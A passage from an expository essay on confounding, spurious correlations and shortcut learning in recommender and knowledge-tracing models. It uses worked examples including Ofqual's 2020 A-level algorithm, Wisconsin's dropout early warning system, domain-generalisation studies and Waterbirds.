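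The tutoring graph is even odder. S is the student's sequence of answers and D is their success rate on each topic in that sequence, so the arrow from D to S points from an average to the answers it was calculated from.

*Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) discusses variables that are fully determined by other variables. Two quantities calculated from a common source tend to correlate, and Berrie and colleagues call this a tautological association. For instance, GDP per person and carbon emissions per person are both totals divided by population. Such a correlation is not an error, but researchers can easily mistake it for an effect of one quantity on the other. Berrie and colleagues recommend drawing a graph that includes the variables behind each calculated quantity before deciding which of them to study.

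They also warn that the effect of changing a calculated quantity may be undefined. Many combinations of height and weight give the same body mass index, so the effect of changing the index depends on what else changes. Success rates have the same problem. Two students can each get two of four questions on a topic right, one missing the first two and the other missing the last two. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, with the settings from its first example, gives the student who improved a 77% chance of answering the next question correctly and the student who got worse a 47% chance. "Setting the success rate to 50%" therefore has no single effect on the score.

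### The training process and the world

Wang and colleagues justify the arrow from D to U on the grounds that training fits the representation to skewed data. This arrow describes what happens inside a computer program, while users' tastes and clicks exist outside it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* that causal analyses of machine learning often neglect the difference between how data arise and how a model learns from them.

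Qin and colleagues give the example of a set of images in which 90% of the 0s are red and 90% of the 1s are green, so a model can learn to classify them by colour. If a hidden rule determines both the colour and the label, adjusting for colour introduces bias. Qin and colleagues prefer a graph of the training process in which the label and the colour both shape the learned representation. In that graph, adjusting for colour removes bias. Whether to adjust for colour therefore depends on which graph is correct.

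In a trained recommender, the score is a fixed function of the user's and the item's representations. An engineer could replace one user's vector with another's and recalculate the score in an instant. The result would depend only on the new vector and the item, and not on the history that produced the vector. For the model's own score, then,

P(score | do(u), i) = P(score | u, i)

and there is no confounding to remove. One user's record does have a small influence on the item vectors during training, but these no longer change when the model makes predictions.

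Wang and colleagues' graph leads to a different conclusion because D has a separate path to the score through M. An ordinary factorization machine has no such path, since its representations contain everything it has learned about a user's taste in genres. The path exists only in the model Wang and colleagues build as a remedy, which takes a historical distribution as an extra input.

### Ability as the common cause

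A more natural explanation for the link between past and future success is that both depend on ability, which the system doesn't observe. The rival graph is

- ability → past answers → user representation → prediction score
- ability → next answer
- past answers → historical distribution

Past success is a proxy for ability, so it helps predict the next answer even if it has no effect on that answer. In a recommender, taste replaces ability and clicks replace answers.

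Economists face a similar question about employment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, notes that people who have experienced an event are often more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed them, or they may have differed from other people all along. Heckman illustrates both explanations with urns from which people draw red and black balls, where red means that the event occurs.

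An urn can represent each student, with a red ball standing for a correct answer. In one version, half the students have urns with 80% red balls, half have urns with 20%, and they all put each ball back after drawing it. The chance of red on the first draw is 50%. After a red ball, the chance of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because the student probably has an 80% urn. In another version, every urn starts with one red and one black ball, and a student who draws red puts the ball back along with another red one. The chance of a second red ball is then 2/3, or about 0.67.

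An observer who looked only at what follows a red ball could hardly tell these versions apart. They would differ if somebody leaked the answer to the first question, so that everyone got it right. The average chance of success on the second question would stay at 50% if the urns differed from the start, but everyone's chance would rise to 67% if success itself changes the urn.

Heckman adds a version in which the urns' contents change at random, independently of the draws, so old results gradually lose their value as evidence. Students who learn or forget things between sessions are a bit like these urns.

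To distinguish the explanations, researchers need to follow the same people over time and allow for stable and changing differences between them. Heckman did this for married women's employment and found that, among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made later work more likely. Methods that did not properly allow for the differences between women greatly overstated this effect. The effect was weak among younger women.

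Both mechanisms probably apply to real students, since some are better at mathematics from the start and all learn from practice. A model that only predicts the next answer can use past success in either case. But the distinction matters for estimating what would happen if a student's past had been different.

### What counts as a confounder

*On the Definition of a Confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) shows that a variable can be associated with both the presumed cause and the outcome without being a confounder, although statisticians used to define confounders by those associations. Suppose one hidden factor affects the cause and a variable C, while another affects the outcome and C. Adjusting for C then creates bias where there was none, even though C is associated with both the cause and the outcome.

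VanderWeele and Shpitser base their own definition on sets of variables. A set S is sufficient if, among people with the same values of S, the cause A is independent of Y_a, the outcome each person would have if A were set to a given value a (Y_a ⊥ A | S). The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A confounder is a variable that precedes the cause, or at least is not affected by it, and belongs to some minimally sufficient set. They call a variable that can reduce bias but never eliminate it a surrogate confounder.

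In the example of stained fingers and cancer, smoking is a confounder because adjusting for it is sufficient but some adjustment is necessary. The number of lighters a person owns would be a surrogate confounder, because it gives only partial information about smoking.

In the graph of Wang and colleagues, D meets this definition. The cause is the user representation, U, and the outcome is the score, Y. Apart from the effect of U itself, the path U ← D → M → Y connects them. Adjusting for D blocks this path, so D alone is a minimally sufficient set. The adjustment is difficult in practice because each user has only one history and the same representation never appears in the data with a different D.

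Under the rival graph, whether D is a confounder depends on the outcome. If the outcome is the model's score, no path needs blocking, so no adjustment is needed and D is not a confounder.

If the outcome is the student's next answer, ability is a confounder because it affects both that answer and the record that produces the representation. Adjusting for either ability or the complete record would remove this confounding. D, the student's past success rates, is normally a surrogate confounder because it leaves out information such as the order of the answers. It would be a full confounder only if it captured all the information about ability in the record.

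But removing this confounding would make the representation useless for prediction. A vector in a computer affects what a student knows only through the exercises that the tutor chooses. If those stay the same, P(next answer | do(u)) equals the overall success rate on the question for every u. The representation predicts answers because it shares a cause with them, just as stained fingers predict cancer because smoking causes both.

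Under the graph of Wang and colleagues, a model should therefore rely less on the user's own success rates, while under the rival graph it should use them as well as it can, along with the order of the answers and the difficulty of the questions. Averaging over other people's success rates could even make the original problem worse. A student who has failed 80% of questions would get scores closer to those of an average student, and Zhou and colleagues already consider this student's scores too high.

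VanderWeele and Shpitser stress that researchers cannot tell from data alone whether a variable is a confounder, because the answer depends on causal assumptions. Here, though, some of the disputed arrows describe software, so researchers can check them by reading the code. For an ordinary recommender or knowledge tracing model, that check favours the rival graph.

### When the exercise is the cause

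Past success can still be a confounder if the presumed cause is the exercise or film that the system offers. Imagine a tutor with 100 strong and 100 weak students, and a hard exercise that 60% of the strong students and 20% of the weak ones would get right. Going by past results, the tutor gives it to 90 strong students and 10 weak ones, and 54 of the strong students and 2 of the weak ones answer correctly. The recorded success rate is 56%, but it would have been 40% if all 200 students had tried the exercise. Past success affects who gets the exercise, and it is a proxy for the ability that affects the answer.

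*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) uses this kind of graph for recommenders, with the item as the cause and the user representation as the confounder. This reverses the user representation's role in Wang and colleagues' work. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, also treat the recommended item as the cause. They note that a service has access to everything that went into its past recommendations, so it can avoid confounding by including all of it in the model. Problems arise when engineers leave some of it out.

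They simulated a service that recommends items using one user feature, adds a second feature to improve its recommendations, and later drops it to save effort. The model that replaces it learns from a day on which the second feature still influenced the recommendations. Because this model ignores that feature, it misjudges which items work best, and the click rate falls. The correct estimate for a recommendation a and the remaining feature x₁ would average over the second feature:

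P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁), summed over the values of x₂

In the simulation, the problem disappeared after a day, because each model learned only from the previous day's data. It lasted longer when the service compared the models with and without the second feature in an A/B test and trained both on the combined data. Training each model only on its own data solved the problem but gave each model less data.

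In the tutor example, the equivalent fix is to give the model each student's past results. The model can then predict a 60% success rate for strong students and 20% for weak ones, even though the tutor chose who got the exercise.

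## When a user's record is evidence and when it misleads

If ability drives both past and future answers, a student's success rate is useful evidence about the next answer even though it doesn't cause that answer. Papers on debiasing often call such a correlation spurious and try to remove it. Whether removing it helps depends on what is wrong with the correlation, and researchers use "spurious" for several different faults.

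### Four meanings of "spurious"

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that comes from coincidence or a common cause, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. The most common objection to these correlations was that they fail in new data (126 papers). Other objections were that they had nothing to do with the task (104), that they did harm (80), and that a person would not use them (53). Some papers raised more than one objection.

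These faults often occur together. Bell and Wang give the example of a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that instead learned to recognise a metal token technicians place on the patient. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, its position differs between hospitals, it gives a doctor no information about the lungs, and relying on it could lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combine two of the faults in one definition, describing features such as an image's background as nonessential and calling them spurious because their correlations with the labels tend to change.

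Four meanings are worth distinguishing in models that predict what users will do. X is a feature, such as a past success rate, and Y is the recorded outcome that the model predicts.

- Not causal: X and Y are correlated, but setting X would not change Y. P(Y | X) varies with X, while P(Y | do(X)) does not.
- Not stable: P(Y | X) in the training data differs from P(Y | X) in the place or period where people use the model.
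- Not relevant: X helps to predict Y, but not the quantity that the decision is really about, such as what a student knows.
- Unfair to rely on: using X makes a decision about a person depend on something that should not count for or against them.

Data can show whether a correlation is stable. Its relevance depends on the purpose of the prediction, and the fairness of using it depends on both that purpose and what happens to people with low scores.

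Causation is harder to check, because researchers can seldom set X. Qin and colleagues use a definition that needs only observed correlations. For example, painting houses is correlated with stained fingers but not with lung cancer, so stains can't be causing cancer, or painters would have more of it. Working with asbestos is correlated with cancer but not with stains, so cancer can't be causing stains. Something else must explain the correlation between the two. To apply this to past success, researchers would need something that raises students' earlier marks without making them more able, such as a leaked answer key.

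Qin and colleagues add that selection can produce a non-causal correlation. If a remedial class takes students who are weak in algebra or in geometry, those in the class who are good at geometry will tend to be weak in algebra, even if the two abilities are unrelated among students as a whole. A teacher could still rely on this correlation as long as the admission rule stays the same.

### Sound in one sense and spurious in another

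The four meanings give different verdicts on some ordinary cases:

| Correlation | Causal? | Stable? | Relevant? | Fair to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong answers and the next answer, for a student who has just learned the topic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A history of only action films and the next choice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A slow internet connection and answers recorded as wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
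| A school's past results and a pupil's own result | Partly | Mostly | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |

Suppose a student gets ten questions on a topic wrong and then comes to understand it through a lesson outside the tutoring system. With the settings used earlier, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing predicts a 28% chance of a correct answer, although the true chance is now 90%. After one, two and three correct answers, the prediction rises to 50%, 76% and 87%. The record misleads the model at first, but the model soon recovers because it takes the order of the answers into account. A model that used only the overall success rate, which is still 3 out of 13 (23%), would underestimate this student for much longer. A low prediction is right for the many students who get ten questions wrong and have had no such lesson.

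Wang and colleagues make an exception for the viewer who only ever wants action films. They compare the mix of genres in the first and second halves of each user's history. The more the mix has changed, the more weight they give to the score that corrects for the history, and the less to the ordinary score. If both halves contain only action films, the user gets the ordinary score. This rule is sensible, but it tests whether the user's tastes are stable. In their causal graph, the history confounds the scores of all users, whether or not their tastes change, so the graph alone gives no reason to treat them differently.

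A causal relationship can also mislead, as in the case of the slow connection. Suppose a tutoring system marks late answers wrong. Connection speed then affects the recorded outcome in any school that uses the system, but it is not evidence of what the student knows. A model that used connection speed would predict the records better but choose worse exercises. Removing only the non-causal correlations would leave this correlation in place.

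Bell and Wang describe a stable correlation that is unfair to use. Posts that mention certain minority groups are more likely to be abusive, because abusers target those groups. A filter that relies on this correlation will also remove harmless posts in which members of the groups describe themselves.

### Grading pupils by their school's past results

Grading strong pupils in weak schools became a national problem in England in 2020, when the government cancelled A-levels, the exams most applicants to English universities take at 18, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students. The teachers' grades were much higher overall than those of previous years, and Ofqual used a statistical model to keep national results in line with the past.

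For a large class, the model ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019, and adjusted them if this year's class had done better or worse than earlier classes in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. For each grade, the formula was

share in 2020 = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's earlier students who got the grade, q is the share of this year's class expected to get it based on their GCSE results, p is the share of the earlier students expected to get it based on theirs, and r is the proportion of this year's students whose GCSE results could be matched. The students whom teachers had ranked highest got the highest grades. Ofqual then made adjustments at national level.

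In a hypothetical class of 20, judging by GCSEs, 19 students each have a 5% chance of an A and one outstanding student has a 65% chance. The expected share of As is q = (19 × 0.05 + 0.65)/20 = 0.08. Nobody at the school has had an A in the subject for the past three years, so C = 0. Each of those earlier students had a 5% chance, judging by their GCSEs, so p = 0.05. If all the GCSE results are available, the formula gives the class a share of 0.03, or 0.6 of an A. The outstanding student may well miss out, because their GCSEs count only as one-twentieth of the class's average and their work during the course counts only through their rank.

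Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to how a small class will do. Where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, students received their teachers' grades. For between five and 15 entries, the model blended the teachers' grades with its own, and above 15 it used only its own. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited more from their teachers' generous grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

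When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, most of them by one grade, and 2.2% were higher. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019.

The 39.1% figure is not an error rate, because nobody knows what students would have achieved in the exams, and many of the teachers' estimates were probably too high. The school's record was reasonable evidence for forecasting a large class's overall results, which usually change little from year to year. But an A-level grade is supposed to certify what one student can do. Earlier students' results were largely irrelevant to that, and many people thought it unfair to hold them against a student who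 had no influence on them. A better estimate of the school's causal effect on its pupils would not have answered this objection.

### Warnings about dropping out in Wisconsin

Wisconsin also uses information about schools to make predictions about pupils, but it does so to offer help. Since 2012, the state's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses over 40 features, including test scores, race, family income and the size of the school. The system labels pupils high risk if they score below about 0.755 and low risk if they score above about 0.815. About 11% of pupils are labelled high risk, and the state recommends that schools attend to them first.

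*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of the high-risk ones. With an AUC of 0.80, the system ranks pupils fairly well, but most of those it labels high-risk still graduate on time.

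This might mean the warnings work, because schools help the pupils at risk. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk, who should be almost identical apart from the label. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The system may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Even if the estimate is right, most of the high-risk pupils who graduated would have done so without the label.

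The effect of race is harder to interpret. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), an internal state analysis found that the rate of false alarms was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and was also higher for Hispanic pupils. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that scores were lower for White pupils than for equally at-risk pupils of other races. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, scores were around 0.35 for White pupils and around 0.6 for non-White pupils. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore reach these White pupils first.

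Both findings can be true, because a "false alarm rate" can mean two things. Take two invented groups of 1,000 pupils, with graduation rates close to those of Black and White pupils in Wisconsin:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 750 | 940 |
| Receive a high-risk label | 400 | 50 |
| Receive the label but graduate | 240 | 40 |
| Share of labels that prove wrong | 60% | 80% |
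| Share of graduates who had the label | 32% | 4% |

Pupils who will graduate are eight times as likely to receive a label if they are in group A rather than group B, even though a label is more likely to be wrong for a pupil in group B. Perdomo and colleagues' results are about how accurate a given score is, so the gap The Markup reports is probably in the share of graduates who had the label.

Whether that gap is harmful depends on what the label leads to. Group A gets more of the benefit if labeled pupils receive tutoring, but more of the harm if teachers expect less of them. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, told The Markup that the system labels children without giving them a chance. The correlation between race and graduation in Wisconsin is strong, persistent and useful for forecasting. But it is largely a result of segregation and poverty, so its persistence and usefulness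 don't settle whether the state should use it.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needs individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another on only the school and district features, then tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores from the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of the 11% with the lowest scores from the other model. They conclude that help would do about as much good for either group, assuming it raises any pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount unless that chance is already close to 100%.

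The school-only model gives the same score to everyone in the same school environment, so it misses struggling pupils in successful schools. The full model gave about 10% of the pupils in the test less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-only model did not class them as high-risk. In England, a strong pupil in a weak school could lose a university place because of the school's record. The equivalent mistake in Wisconsin would deprive a struggling pupil in a successful school of some extra help, though Perdomo and colleagues expect successful schools to have more staff time for the few pupils who need it.

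### Do causes predict better in new places?

One argument for removing non-causal correlations is that they are less stable than causal ones. Smoking causes lung cancer in any town, while stained fingers predict cancer only where most of the stains come from smoking. A model that uses smoking should therefore still work in a town full of painters, while one that uses stains may fail.

The mathematical version assumes that the outcome is a fixed function of its causes plus random noise. If a new population differs only in its feature values, however much, the function stays the same, and a model that has learned it has the smallest possible worst-case error. This holds only if the data include all the direct causes and nothing else that affects the outcome changes.

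This idea is popular in medicine. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only direct causes of the outcome. Its developers trained it on patients aged up to 75 and report high accuracy for older patients, but they accept that other variables may contain information that the causes don't. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a looser approach to causal feature selection that also allows effects of the outcome, such as a disease's symptoms.

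In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models in some and test them in others. They used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For predicting diabetes, for instance, they counted education and former smoking as causes, obesity as only "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as a consequence.

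In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the original and new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. They also lost no less accuracy than the all-feature models when moved to a new domain, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. In the five tasks that included consequences of the outcome as features, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

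The comparison with clear causes is rather one-sided because Nastl and Hardt chose them so cautiously. To predict deaths in hospital, they kept five of 7,491 features, and a model with so little information is bound to be weak in any domain. The arguably causal features are a fairer test, and the difference was much smaller there. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models with these features lost about as much accuracy in new domains as models with all the features. This result gives no reason to discard the remaining features, but it also doesn't show that causes are especially unreliable.

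The only exception was the task of predicting whether students on ASSISTments would answer a question correctly. Some models did better in new domains without one feature, the skill that the question tested, even though that skill clearly affects whether a student gets the question right. Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result. Perhaps some skills were easier in the training domains than in the new ones, so the models relied on success rates that no longer applied. If so, a feature that affects the outcome made predictions worse because its effect differed between domains.

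### Replies to the test

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. For example, the relationships of place of birth and race with income differed greatly between domains. For many of the non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed. They suspect that some features were misclassified or that there were hidden common causes, in which case the test did not meet the conditions of the theory.

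They illustrate the theory with simulated data, in which

y = a × x + s × b × r + noise

In this simplified version, x is a causal feature, r is a single non-causal one, a and b are fixed weights, and s is 1 in the training data. If x and r are independent, and r and the noise both have a variance of 1, the average squared error in a new domain is

- 1 + b² × (1 − s)² for a model that uses both features
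- 1 + b² × s² for a model that uses only x

The model with both features performs better if s stays at 1, but the model with only x performs better if s changes to −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y. The two perform equally well at s = 0.5, so discarding r helps only if its relationship with y loses more than half its strength. If the formula is read as a causal equation, however, r is also a cause of y. The simulation shows the danger of unstable features, whether or not they are causal.

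*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) also blames hidden common causes. Suppose that students at a weak school do 10 or 20 practice exercises and score 30% or 40% respectively on a test, while students at a strong school do 0 or 10 and score 60% or 70%. Each exercise adds one percentage point at both schools. But a straight line fitted to all the students together falls by one point per exercise, because the weak school, where scores are lower, sets more exercises. A model that uses only practice will therefore give bad advice and poor predictions for a school with a different mix of students, even though practice does improve results.

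Reddy and colleagues show that a feature can improve predictions in new settings if it is a proxy for the hidden cause, even if it has no effect on the outcome. In the example, the school's average mark in an earlier test could be such a proxy. A student's past success rate can likewise be a proxy for ability. In the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, decision-tree models reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with clear causes, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the improvement came from the arguably causal features, and a neural network was slightly less accurate with all features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%).

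Other results suggest that causal methods need not lose much accuracy. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a method for finding rules that hold across environments. On six datasets, as the models grew, the method picked more of the features on Nastl and Hardt's lists of causal features than a standard version did, and its accuracy was broadly similar.

The choice is easier if some outcomes from the new population are available. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this for linear regression. They use plentiful old data to train a model on each of several sets of features that might be stable, then use a few new cases to choose between the models. If the best model's average squared error is lower than its rivals' by Δ, the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional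 to 1/Δ, so a difference one tenth as large requires about ten times as many cases. With too few cases, no method can reliably identify the best model.

Causal knowledge helps most when populations differ greatly, because the models then tend to differ greatly too. After a small change, the models are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. A tutoring company that moves into a new school could use the first weeks of answers to check whether past success rates still predict as they did before, without first settling whether those rates are a cause.

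## How models come to rely on shortcuts

A model may learn a shortcut, a rule that works for most users, even when the training data contain more reliable evidence about each user. The shortcut lowers the loss for most cases and is usually simple enough to learn early. Once the model has learned it, most cases no longer produce errors it could learn a harder rule from.

### A model with two features

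Suppose a tutoring model uses only two features to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The shortcut is whether students usually get the question right, which matches the result in 90 of 100 training cases. The signal is a pattern in the student's own record that matches the result in all 100. No real record is this reliable, but assuming one makes it easy to see when the model is at fault.

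Each feature is positive if it points to a correct answer and negative if it points to a wrong one. The shortcut takes the values 3 and −3, and the signal takes the values 1 and −1, so the same change in weight moves the score further for the shortcut. This represents a feature that is easy for the model to pick up. The prediction score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × shortcut + w₂ × signal))

Both weights start at 0. At each training step, each weight changes by 0.1 times the average of (r − p) × its feature, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This average is the push on the weight, and moving the weight in that direction lowers the log loss.

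At the start, every score is 0.5. The push on the signal's weight is 0.5, because the signal is right every time. The push on the shortcut's weight is

0.9 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.2

The shortcut's weight therefore grows 2.4 times as fast, even though the shortcut is wrong in ten cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a neural network, which learns the shortcut faster at first if

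shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > signal strength

Here α is the share of cases in which the shortcut is right. In the example, the left side is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the right side is 1.

| Training steps | Shortcut weight | Signal weight | Probability given to the actual answer, 90 typical cases | Same, 10 atypical cases | Push on signal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
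| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

After ten steps the model is 90% accurate but wrong about all ten atypical cases. It takes about 100 steps to get them right. A model given only the signal would get all 100 cases right after the first step.

The push on the signal shrinks because the shortcut already predicts the typical cases well, so r − p is close to 0 for them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, where the gradient is the set of pushes on all the weights. If the model fits the shortcut completely before it learns anything about the signal, the typical cases have an error of 0.1 and the atypical ones an error of 0.9. The push on the signal is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or in general 2α(1 − α). With a shortcut that is right 99%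 of the time, the push falls from its original 0.5 to about 0.02, and the model needs roughly 1,500 steps to get the atypical cases right.

### Memorising the exceptions

In this example, starvation only delays the model's learning of the signal, because the ten atypical cases keep producing large errors that only the signal can reduce. A model with more features can use those features to reduce the errors instead.

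In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic model on 1,000 cases with 300 features. One feature predicted the label perfectly, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and had values ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On new cases, it was about 90% accurate when the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate when the shortcut was wrong.

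The model had memorised the exceptions. Each training case has its own combination of 298 random numbers, so small weights on the noise can correct the hundred or so cases that the shortcut gets wrong, but these weights don't help with new cases. Puli and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will depend more on the shortcut than on the signal if the exceptions are few, the noise features are numerous and the shortcut is strong enough. This happens because minimising log loss leads to rules that separate the training cases with small weights, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight. They reduced the problem with loss functions that stop decreasing once a prediction is confident enough.

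Neural networks can also ignore a useful feature even when the data contain no noise to memorise. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When both coordinates were necessary, it learned a curved boundary that used both. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough, the network ignored the vertical one, and neither longer training nor the usual safeguards against overfitting changed this. The paper also notes that if the dominant feature stays reliable in new data, ignoring weaker features keeps the network from overfitting to them.

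### Predicting answers without the student

In tutoring, an obvious possible shortcut is to predict that a student will get a question right if most students do, and wrong if most don't. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works on its own in *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*. For each question, their baseline predicts whichever outcome was more frequent in the training data. It uses no information about the individual student, yet it is right 67% of the time on two ASSISTments datasets and 69% on EdNet.

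They then tested three neural models on a rebalanced test set. Suppose the original test set contains 80 right and 20 wrong answers to a question. The rebalanced set also has 100 answers, but 50 are drawn at random from the right answers and 50 from the wrong ones, so some wrong answers appear several times and some right ones drop out. The training data don't change, and the models still receive each student's full history. Only the set of predictions being scored is different. Always predicting the usual answer now gives 50% accuracy.

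The average accuracy of the three models fell by 11.2 points on the 2009 ASSISTments data, 10.2 points on the 2017 data and 17.3 points on EdNet. Adding these drops to the scores on the rebalanced tests gives the accuracy on the original tests:

| | Question-only baseline | Three models, original test | Three models, rebalanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 60.5% |
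| ASSISTments 2017 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| EdNet | 69.3% | 69.4% | 52.2% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the models owe much of their success to memorising the usual answers, and propose a remedy, CORE, that subtracts the question's own contribution from the score. Even perfect forecasts would lose accuracy on a rebalanced test, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of the fault. The first two columns, which are easier to interpret, show that knowing the student's history adds four or five points of accuracy on ASSISTments and almost nothing on EdNet. The gain in AUC is slightly larger on ASSISTments (about 0.76 against 0.68) but again very small on EdNet (0.71 against 0.70).

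A model that predicts students' answers should use the difficulty of the question, because difficulty affects the answers. Difficulty becomes a shortcut if the model learns it instead of learning about the student from the record, or if a tutor treats the score as a measure of knowledge. The results don't show whether the models fail to use information in the records or the records contain little more to learn.

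*A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier finding that neural models beat older ones partly because they predict better when a student starts practising a skill. The student has no record on that skill yet, so the advantage must come from the questions or from the student's work on other skills. Language models make little use of students' histories. Those tested in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) barely matched a trivial baseline and were much better at anticipating correct answers than wrong ones.

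### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers can separate neglect from lack of evidence more easily with images, because they can build a dataset in which the right signal is always present. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the exact numbers of training images:

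| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. When training stopped early, the network was 93.8% accurate on average in testing, but only 6.7% accurate on its worst group. After full training, it classified every training image correctly, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. As in the two-feature model, the network seems to have learned the shortcut first. Longer training improved accuracy on the exceptions, but the gap between 100% in training and 60% in testing suggests that the network memorised many of them.

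Model size affects how easily a model can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the four groups had equal total weight in training. A small model had an error rate of 26.6% on its worst group, while models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%. The small model could not memorise the exceptions, so it had to find a rule that also worked for them. Without the equal weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, larger models were generally no worse on the worst group and larger pretrained ones often did better, so size alone doesn't make a model rely on shortcuts.

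### Learning a shortcut and dropping it

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) examines when a small neural network's learning of the signal catches up with its learning of a shortcut. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different. This signal is harder to learn than a single feature because neither input predicts the label by itself. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most cases.

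They prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the network learns the shortcut exponentially fast and its large, confident scores then suppress the signal. Accuracy approaches 100% on typical cases and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the signal if the shortcut were absent. In simulations with more exceptions, the signal eventually overtook the shortcut. A simplified version of their theory has the signal growing at a rate of

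2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%.

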